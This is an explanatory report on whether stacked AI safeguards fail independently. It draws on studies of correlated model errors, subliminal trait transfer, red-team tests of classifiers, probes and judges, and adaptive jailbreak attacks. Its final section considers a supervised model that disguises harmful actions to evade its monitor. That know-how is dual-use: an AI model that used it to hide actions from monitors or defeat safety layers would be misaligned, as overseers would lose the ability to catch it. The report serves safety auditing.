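For AI safety, these results apply most directly to safety layers that are ordinary code, such as permission rules and sandbox settings. If a company has coding agents write two such layers, it shouldn't count the layers as independent just because the agents came from different developers. The circle mistake appeared in several agents' programs and in all three languages. A person who knows the subject could write one of the layers, and the results for mixed human and model pairs give some reason to think this would help.

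Applying these results to classifiers and language-model judges is an extrapolation. The experiments compared programs that did the same job with the same inputs, so they tested differences between programmers, agents and languages but not differences in function or signal. An auditor therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a language-model judge and a permission limit fail together. The results do suggest that an auditor should give little credit for separate teams or different programming languages alone.

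The researchers also had a reference program that supplied the right answer to every test. No such program exists for deciding whether a request is harmful, and people disagree about borderline cases. Knight and Leveson recognized that a fault shared by their reference program and all 27 students' programs would have gone unnoticed.

The circle mistake affected only about 400 of the million random inputs, but an attacker who knew about it could choose three suitable points and make all 16 programs fail every time.

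## Measurements of shared errors between AI models

Ron and colleagues could count shared failures because they ran all 48 of their programs on the same tests. Public leaderboards allow a similar comparison of AI models because they publish how hundreds of models answered the same exam questions. Researchers have used these records and their own experiments to check whether models with different developers, architectures or training data make different mistakes.

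### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models on three data sets. Two came from leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

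HELM questions have four options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but models there matched 42.3% of the time on average. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

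For the third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves, treated the gap between a model's rating and theirs as its error, and measured how strongly the errors of any two models correlated.

They then estimated by regression how much each common attribute adds.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
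| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Expected from independent errors | 12.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Two average models from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same developer adds | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | 0.02 (not statistically significant) |
| Same base architecture adds | 7.6 points | not estimated | not estimated |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate adds | 5.0 points | 13.6 points | 0.09 |

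The 39.8% estimate for Hugging Face applies to two models that differ in both developer and architecture, and it is still three times the chance rate. The estimate would be 54% if they shared a developer and architecture, so changing both attributes removes only about a third of the agreement above chance. On HELM, changing the developer removes about 7% of that agreement.

On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much for shared errors as having the same developer, which weakens the case for treating a different developer as a sign of independence. A company would choose accurate models as judges for a safety system. If it picks the best model from each of two developers, the different developers reduce shared errors a little, but the models' high accuracy increases them more.

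Models from different developers may also have an undisclosed relationship. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. For two Llama models known to be related, the figure was 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models.

The researchers also simulated a job market that works like a stack of layers. Each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants, so if 20 employers ranked them independently, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants surely deserved to be rejected everywhere, so not all of the gap is error, but the product rule would have badly underestimated how many applicants got no interview.

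### Shared errors and faulty answer keys

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. The résumé figure is the most doubtful, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, both models look too generous.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem in exam questions, and it gets worse as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 in 100 four-option questions and two models otherwise make mistakes independently. If each model picks the truly correct answer 60% of the time, the two will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each picks it 90% of the time, they will match on about 73%, because they make few real mistakes and usually agree where the key is wrong. Accurate models could therefore appear to share errors when both are correct.

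This may not explain the whole trend, since the 3% is only an assumption. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so better models may prefer them. The estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the Hugging Face regression seems to treat 60,726 pairs of models as independent observations when they come from only 349 models.

### CAPA

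Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. CAPA uses the average over all questions. The expected agreement is

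a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1),

where a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

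Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence and each gets 70 right. Their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52. If both are right on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 16, they agree on 76, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 = 0.5.

The table compares that pair with two others whose models also get 70 right each. Independent models would both be wrong on 9 questions.

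| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.27 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 100% | 0.13 |

For safety layers, only the "both wrong" column matters, because an attack gets through whenever both layers miss it, whatever mistake each one made. Pairs A and B would therefore be equally bad. Pair C would be as good as an independent pair, yet it has the highest agreement rate on the measure that Kim and colleagues used. That measure reflects how similar the mistakes are when both layers are wrong, but not how often both are wrong.

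The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong also can't distinguish between pairs of layers that only allow or block. With two possible verdicts, two wrong layers always agree, so the rate would be 100% for every pair. CAPA still works in that case because it reduces to an older measure of whether two models are right and wrong on the same items.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

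Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language-model judges are lenient toward models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA between each model and each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is justified, because similarity and accuracy are correlated. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 marked the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as right 71% of the time and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice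 version and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they graded models against the answers of one model, the judge. The method inflated the scores of most models that were less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. The effect was larger for models from the judge's company.

The equivalent in a safety system would be a judge that approves a harmful plan because it shares the misconception behind the plan, such as the belief that some mixture of chemicals is harmless. Choosing a judge from another company helps if that judge is actually different, but it may not be. The link between similarity and leniency is a correlation. Goel and colleagues point out that to show similarity causes the leniency, a researcher would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

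Some developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two are functionally similar. An auditor would need to know this before counting them as separate layers, and couldn't learn it from their names.

### More capable models are more alike

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that one company's related models wouldn't distort the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

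A preliminary analysis ruled out some simple explanations. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, didn't seem to be enough to make models more diverse. The trend was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers also teach refusals during instruction tuning, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that safety training makes models differ from one another.

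Van der Meulen found the same pattern in human-written programs. In both cases, better versions can still fail together less often. Two models with independent errors that are each wrong 40% of the time are both wrong on 16% of questions. If two better models are each wrong 10% of the time and half of one's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong on 5%. The better pair is safer, even though its joint error rate is five times the 1% expected if the errors were independent.

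The leaderboard models date from early 2025 or before, but the 38 that Tieman and Markou compared include newer ones such as GPT-5.6. On ten benchmarks, they took the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated how often this would happen by chance from how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other 36 models. This baseline is better than random guessing because it allows for tempting wrong answers, but it hides some shared error, because it counts a mistake that nearly every model makes as partly due to chance.

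Even on this stricter measure, correlated failure stayed above chance on average. The researchers measured how different two models are by how much better a compression program shrinks their answers together than separately. This modestly predicted correlated failure, with the chance-corrected score falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict it, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends. An auditor who asks two judges a few open questions and gets different opinions therefore learns little about whether they fail independently.

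### Answers without options

Models also share errors when they answer freely, without multiple-choice options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 15 small models estimated quantities, a task where the usual error is being off by a power of ten. The errors of different models correlated at 0.591. At that correlation, averaging 30 estimates is about as accurate as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them.

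The paper does not establish what causes the shared errors. Models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, but wrong reference answers or oddly built questions would produce the same pattern.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are hard to interpret because much of a forecasting error comes from chance. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors match perfectly, although neither could have done better. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. The three companies' models do seem to forecast alike, but the correlations don't measure how far they share blind spots.

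Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tend to get right or wrong together, which would suggest shared gaps in knowledge. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on a single small model. Such preferences could make weak models choose the same answers when they guess, but they are a poor explanation for agreement among accurate models, which guess less.

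### Traits passed through unrelated data

None of these studies controlled the models' training data, so they can't show whether shared data caused the shared errors. Experiments on subliminal learning come closer to showing this. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the subliminal learning procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student's training data doesn't include the instruction, but when asked for its favorite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

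Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to have the same base model. Their explanation is that if both start from the same internal values, a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that the link between a trait and particular numbers is essentially an accident of a network's starting values, so a student with different starting values can't decode it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports supporting evidence from two versions of one model, OLMo 3. The internal pattern for a trait in one version helped predict the numbers the other version wrote under that trait's influence. This didn't happen between model families.

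Abilities can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters got 97.6% right. A student with the same base model, trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions, improved by 16.8 percentage points, or by 32.5 points in a version of the experiment designed for stronger transfer. A student from another model family, Nemotron, got 9.5% right, compared with 9.3% for a control.

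These results would make lineage a clean test for auditors, since models with the same parent would share traits and models with different parents would not. Later work has complicated both parts of that test. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model. It depended on the size of the add-on parameters they trained in place of the whole model, and it mostly disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

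Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. They also dispute that the teacher and student need a common base. Their experiment is the closest to a controlled test of training data, because they used families of models that differ in one respect at a time. The table gives their results for students that learned from a teacher's numbers. The first four rows are for one-billion-parameter OLMo models. The middle column is the share of training runs in which the student's preference was stronger than in every control run, and the last column is the median increase in those runs.

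| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting values, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different starting values, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Different starting values and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Different architecture (OLMo and Pythia) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Changing the training corpus greatly weakened the transfer but didn't stop it. Changing only the initial weights weakened it almost as much, even though both models were trained on the same text. Transfer through the numbers therefore seems to depend more on how closely related the networks are than on the knowledge they share.

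Developers also commonly build a small "student" model by training it to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed a preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and that teachers with the same base model as the student were not consistently better at passing it on. So a developer who distills a classifier this way from another company's model can't assume that it learns only the intended skill.

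Other 2026 results fall between these positions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. The paper also cites work in which traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose, which developers mostly train on, than through numbers.

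For an audit, this supports tracing lineage through model outputs as well as base models, as the proposed training-data criteria do. It also shows that a developer can't make generated data safe just by removing explicit references to an unwanted trait. However, the experiments by Tang and colleagues differed greatly from safety layers, mostly testing animal preferences in very small models. In their Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's language got worse. They measured whether a trait passes from one model to another, but not whether the two models then fail on the same inputs.

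### One lighthouse keeper, four developers

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found similarities among models that weren't deliberately trained on each other's outputs. Hamilton and Mimno prompted four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a total of 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". Over half mentioned a lighthouse, and "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

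The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so the Cornell researchers could look for the source. The words were rare in the web text the model first learned from, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training contained any of them. The share of stories containing them rose over the stages of that training, from 3.0% of the stories the model learned to imitate, to 8.0% in the stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers, to 10.9% in the reinforcement learning stage.

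Hamilton and Mimno infer that all four developers probably used the same preference data. That's plausible, but nobody outside the other three companies can check it. They also speculate that this kind of training may push a model toward the tamest stories it has seen and away from adult content and copyrighted characters. If that were the main cause, four companies with entirely separate data could still produce models that write the same lighthouse stories, because all four reward harmlessness.

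If the data are responsible, an auditor can ask for separate preference data. But if the pressure toward harmlessness is responsible, separate data won't help much, and two refusal-trained models may handle borderline requests alike because their developers wanted the same thing. Either way, fewer than 4% of the later training stories apparently shaped most of what the model wrote, so an auditor could be wrong to accept a small overlap in safety examples as harmless.

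### Do exam errors stand in for missed harms?

The best argument that models that share errors on exams will also share them in safety checks is that the same networks do both jobs. A language-model judge is usually a general model with instructions, and it can only recognize a dangerous request if it knows enough about the subject. A judge that gets the chemistry wrong and mistakes a dangerous synthesis route for something harmless will pass it, and so will another judge with the same misunderstanding. The judge experiments show this happening with exam answers. Exams also have thousands of questions with agreed answers, so researchers can detect dependence that would be hard to find among harmful requests, where people disagree about the labels.

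The best argument against using shared exam errors to judge whether safety layers are independent is that the layers often fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A model may correctly identify a substance as poisonous and still answer because the request looks like fiction, because the developer's policy allows it or because somebody set the alarm threshold too high. Developers choose policies and thresholds separately, and exams don't test them. Exam questions also lack the deception that attackers use.

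Like the experiments with separately written programs, these studies did not test differences in function or signal. If anything, their results strengthen the case for such differences, because changing only a model's maker seems to reduce shared errors very little.

The objections make it risky to convert an exam result into a joint miss rate, but they don't justify assuming independence. There is no reason to expect models that share so many mistakes about law, chemistry and history to make unrelated mistakes about harm. A company that claims two language-model judges are independent because different developers made them should have to demonstrate it by testing both on harmful requests. Exam results are still useful for choosing which pairs to test first. A pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, which gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, shouldn't count as two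 layers until somebody has shown that they miss harmful requests independently.

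## Tests of combined safeguards, and the problem of an adversary

Exam questions can only suggest which AI safety layers might miss the same attacks. A few research groups have tested the layers directly, alone and together, on inputs known to be harmful. Their tests come close to measuring the conditional miss rate, which determines how much protection a second layer adds, but only for the inputs they chose.

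### Rules and judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tests five safety layers on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might try to take with its tools, such as deleting a company's live database. One layer is a list of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the text of the proposed action. The other four are language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five layers have the same function and use the same signal. The rules differ from the judges in design, logic and training data, since the rules have no training data. The Anthropic judges differ from one another only in which Claude model they use.

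| Pair | Actions each layer missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an Anthropic judge | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |
| Two Anthropic judges | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |

The rules missed 12% of the actions that got past the first judge, about the same as their overall miss rate of 13%. The second judge missed 49% of those actions.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, the paper calculates how many independent layers would let through as much as the pair does:

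equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) ÷ log(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

Two independent layers score 2, and two identical ones score 1. In the table, the rules and the judge together score 2.06, and the two judges score 1.32. Using a judge from a different developer hardly changed the result. Pairs that included a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 1.26 to 1.34, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges. In both ranges, an action counts as missed if a layer refers it to a human instead of blocking it.

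This is good evidence that rules and judges miss different things, but it doesn't show independence. There were few joint misses, and a formal test couldn't establish independence for any of the four pairs of rules and a judge. The rules also had an advantage, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions in the test and patched them after trying them on another.

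The requests in this test specified one version of Anthropic's Opus model, but the service answered 50 of the 112 batches with a different version. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had replied. An auditor could therefore compare two models' attributes carefully and still describe a model that wasn't running.

### Strength against difference

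A company that can add only one more layer may have to choose between a strong layer that resembles the ones it has and a weaker layer that works differently. Suppose the company already uses the three Anthropic judges and is considering OpenAI's judge or the rules. In the same test, if referrals to a human count as misses, OpenAI's judge is the stronger layer on its own, with a miss rate of 9.8% compared with 13.9% for the rules.

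| Layers | Missed out of 560, if referrals count as misses | Missed out of 560, if referrals count as catches |
|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 26 |
| The same, plus OpenAI's judge | 19 | 5 |
| The same, plus the rules | 4 | 4 |

If nobody handles the referrals, the rules are a much better addition than OpenAI's judge. If a human reviewer handles every referral correctly, the two are almost equal, because OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the harmful actions to a human and the rules referred only 3. The value of the fourth judge therefore depends on human review, which the test didn't include.

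Making a layer stronger doesn't necessarily help the whole system. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. The judges already recognized the actions that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, yet it blocked two or three of those that got past each group of three judges.

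A layer whose misses are independent of the first judge's is a better addition than the second Anthropic judge only if it misses less than 49% of attempts, because the second judge missed 49% of what the first one missed. The standard rules were near this limit on the third collection of actions, which is mostly about cloud systems and software delivery. The rules weren't written for that subject, and they missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions, or 53%. The rules with a judge did better than two judges in all 12 comparisons on the second collection, but in only one on the third.

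Among layers of the same kind, skill seems to matter more than origin. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested how well 24 open-weight models from nine pretraining lineages spot deliberate flaws in computer programs. The score measures how reliably a model ranks flawed programs as the most suspicious while its false alarms stay at or below 10%. Guessing scores 0.05 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.80.

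Jha paired each model with partners of similar skill. Partners from a different lineage did no better than partners from the same one, and the difference of −0.008 could easily be due to chance. The gain from combining models also shrank as the models improved. None of the methods that chose panels for weakly correlated scores beat the best single model on new data.

Weak correlation is a poor guide for choosing a pair of detectors, partly because two models can agree for a good reason, such as when both spot the same flaw. Bad detectors often disagree because they are wrong in different places, so an auditor who looks for weakly correlated scores may end up with two of them. The result can also depend on which models are compared. With 22 models, Jha found that models of the same lineage agreed significantly more than others, but the difference was no longer significant with two more models.

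These panels averaged their members' scores, so a weak member could dilute a strong one. That can't happen when each layer can block an action on its own. All the models also read the same code, so Jha's result is about model lineage and isn't evidence against a layer with a different signal or mechanism.

### Text classifiers and activation probes

Anthropic has tested its own safety layers by paying people to try to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier on the prompts to a Claude model and another on its answers. In a separate automated test using attacks held out of training, the model alone refused 14% of attempts, and the model with classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers therefore stopped roughly 94% of the attempts that the model's own refusals missed. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic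 by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

These figures don't show whether the classifiers fail independently of refusal training, but it hardly matters here because the classifiers provide nearly all the protection. Refusal training alone misses 86% of attempts, so the joint miss rate can be at most 1.16 times the product of the two layers' miss rates, however dependent the layers are.

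The two classifiers use different signals, but they have the same developer and were trained on examples that a language model generated from one written list of permitted and forbidden content. Both also depend on the software that acts on their results. During the tests, a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the answer classifier had flagged the text. If several layers rely on the same software to stop an answer, one such bug can disable them all.

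*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements of Anthropic's classifiers, mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found. These are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Arrangement | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
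|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for prompts, one for answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious conversations to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| An activation probe that passes suspicious conversations to a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

One classifier that read the whole conversation did better than two that each read part of it, because some attacks look harmless unless the request and answer are read together. An attribute comparison would record that the two classifiers used different signals, but would not show that neither had enough information. The single classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each classifier could read.

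The researchers used about 7,000 conversations from earlier human attacks to test whether different kinds of layers complement each other, combining layers by averaging their scores. The activation probe was nearly as good as the better text classifier on its own, and the two together did much better than either. Combining two text classifiers improved only modestly on the better one. The probe and the text classifier also agreed less in how they ranked the conversations than the two text classifiers did.

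The probe and the text classifier differ in signal, design and logic, but they share a developer and learned from the same kind of data. The probe learned from labels produced by another Anthropic classifier. The pair would get almost no credit under the proposed training-data criteria, yet they complemented each other. This is some evidence that a different signal or mechanism can outweigh shared data, although the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same conversations they used to score it. However, equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the better text classifier.

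The evidence from live attacks on the probe system is weaker. If it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the original pair of classifiers, testers would find about 3.7 in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed some of the forbidden questions and the testers' rewards between rounds, and the four arrangements didn't all protect the same Claude model.

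The text classifier in the final system receives only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on, so the two don't provide separate chances to stop an attack, and the same is true of OpenAI's two tiers of classifiers. Anthropic combined two different methods partly to save money, and the system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that processes all traffic.

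### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Layers can also differ in when they act. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training text. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. They then tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

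Filtering and circuit breaking had different weaknesses. A model trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge after long retraining on the removed material, but it could use the information if the prompt contained it. Circuit breaking made a model worse at using information from the prompt, but the protection quickly wore off when the researchers retrained the model, even on unrelated text. Models with both safeguards resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either one alone.

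Filtering and circuit breaking protect the same network but differ in training data, stage of development and mechanism. Each seems to be strong where the other is weak, which is the best case in Littlewood and Miller's model. But no AI model, whichever safeguards it had, resisted testers who both retrained it and put the information in the prompt. Each safeguard gave some protection against one of these methods, but an attacker who can change the model can use both at once.

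Retraining by outsiders is mostly a threat to models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent this, so a combination of safeguards that fails for a downloadable model may still be useful for a hosted one.

### Seven safeguards and an attack that adapts

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a test of seven safeguards against an automated attack that adapted to the whole stack. The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that refuses few requests, and included a classifier, two activation probes, a filter for unusual text and a standing instruction that encourages refusal. The attack tried to get the model to comply with 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated it three times.

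| What the attack faced | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 74% |
| The classifier | 3% |
| Each of the other six safeguards | 65% to 75% |
| Those six together, predicted from the separate tests | 47% |
| Those six together, measured | 57% |
| All seven together | 2% |

The prediction of 47% is the share of requests that succeeded against all six safeguards in the separate tests. It already accounts for requests that succeed against every safeguard, but it was still too optimistic. Multiplying the six separate success rates would give a meaningless figure of 14%, because five of the safeguards gave no measurable protection against this attack, and multiplying their rates counts the model's own occasional refusals repeatedly. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

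The stack was nominally diverse, with some safeguards that read text, some that read activations and others that changed how the model answered. But only the classifier stopped most attacks, and with it in place, the other six added nothing the test could detect.

The researchers also checked whether pairs of safeguards failed on the same requests. Two runs of the attack with no safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more strongly correlated than that. How easily the attack succeeded on each request without safeguards accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards other than the classifier. This is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

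Miss rates depended heavily on the attack. The filter for unusual text blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. One probe caught 89% of harmful requests in their plain form but none that the adaptive attack had reworded. The classifier let 3% through under the main attack but 19% under a second attack with a much smaller budget. A miss rate therefore applies to a layer under a particular attack, and an auditor cannot assume it holds for a different one.

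Adding layers also made the system refuse many more harmless questions. In a test with 100 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the model alone refused 8 and the full stack refused 83. The full stack refused 23 that no safeguard refused on its own, because some safeguards change what the others receive. Testing each layer separately would not have revealed this either.

These are small, older models, and the best current systems refuse far more attacks. But the prediction from separate tests was also too low when the researchers repeated the work on Llama 2, which is harder to attack. With the six safeguards, the predicted attack success rate was 1.3%, and the actual rate was 6.3%.

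### An attacker chooses the demand

An intelligent attacker searches for a demand on which every layer fails, so two layers that would almost never fail together by chance may do so as soon as somebody looks for such a demand. On this view, measuring how often layers fail together in ordinary use is pointless, because an attacker can make them fail together.

This is the most serious objection to judging AI layers by their diversity, and it is right about average miss rates. But that doesn't make diversity useless, as the earlier example of hard and easy demands shows. Each layer there fails with probability 0.2 on the 5% of demands that are hard for it, and 0.001 on the rest. The table below compares an ordinary request with requests from two attackers, one who knows what is hard for layer A and one who knows what is hard for both layers.

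| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Ordinary request gets past both | Attacker who knows A's hard demands | Attacker who knows both layers' hard demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0020 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.0010 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One in twenty | 0.00012 | 0.0022 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

If the hard areas coincide, an attacker who picks the worst demand succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they don't overlap, the worst demand is hard for only one layer, and diversity lowers the probability 200-fold, to 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002.

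In the rows in between, an overlap of one in twenty makes the layers almost independent for ordinary requests, but a fully informed attacker succeeds as often as if the layers shared all their hard demands. Only zero overlap helps against this attacker. Most attackers know less, and a partial overlap still makes them search longer than a complete one would. Someone who knows only layer A's weaknesses has a 0.0022 chance of success with an overlap of one in twenty, about 18 times lower than with a complete overlap.

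The number of attempts matters too. Suppose an attacker tries 100 different demands from the worst category, and each has an independent chance of working. If that chance is 0.04, the attacker has a 98% chance of at least one success and needs 25 attempts on average to succeed. If it is 0.0002, the chance of at least one success is 2%, and the average rises to about 5,000 attempts. A patient attacker may still succeed, but 5,000 attempts give account enforcement many more opportunities to notice than 25 do. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so both sets of figures are probably too optimistic.

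The average joint miss rate can fall sharply without making the attacker's task harder. Suppose both layers have the same hard demands, and the developer reduces their share of all demands from 5% to 0.1%. The average joint miss rate falls almost fiftyfold, from 0.0020 to 0.00004, but an attacker who knows where the remaining hard demands are still succeeds with probability 0.04. A wrong requirement creates the same problem, because an attacker needs to discover it only once.

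Security researchers reached similar conclusions before language models became common. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* credits Littlewood and Strigini with extending the theory of diverse software to security in 2004, treating the adversary as the common cause of failure. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) explains why identical copies offer so little protection from deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds a vulnerability in one type of component can usually compromise every copy of that component. Using a different type of component at least makes the attacker look for a second vulnerability.

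Against attackers, the effort needed to get past the layers together, compared with each one alone, is a better measure than a miss rate. Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring this. Four of the attacks on its original pair of classifiers worked on all eight forbidden questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the single classifier that read whole conversations took 100 hours. An auditor could ask the same testers to attack each layer alone and then both together. If beating both takes hardly any longer than beating the harder one, the other layer adds little protection.

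An attacker can also practice privately on a layer that anyone can download, and then make only a few attempts on the real system. A layer that a developer adapted from an open-weight classifier may be nearly as exposed as the original. The nuclear attributes don't cover an attacker's access to a layer, so an audit of AI layers should record separately who can obtain each layer or its base model.

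### When the supervised model is the adversary

The adversary may also be the AI model that the layers supervise. If a model had acquired harmful goals, its refusals would fail, and it might also try to hide its actions from the monitor. One cause would then affect both layers, even if the monitor had a different developer, architecture and training data.

The product rule can be badly wrong in this situation, because developers usually measure a monitor on harmful actions that nobody tried to disguise. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 task out of 1,000, and its monitor misses 1% of harmful actions in tests. Multiplying these rates predicts an undetected harmful action in 1 task out of 100,000. If the model disguises every harmful action and the monitor misses 30% of disguised ones, the actual rate is 3 in 10,000, thirty times as high. To measure the miss rate on disguised actions,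 a developer would have to test the monitor on a model that is trying to deceive it. OpenAI's sabotage tests of Astra are a step in that direction.

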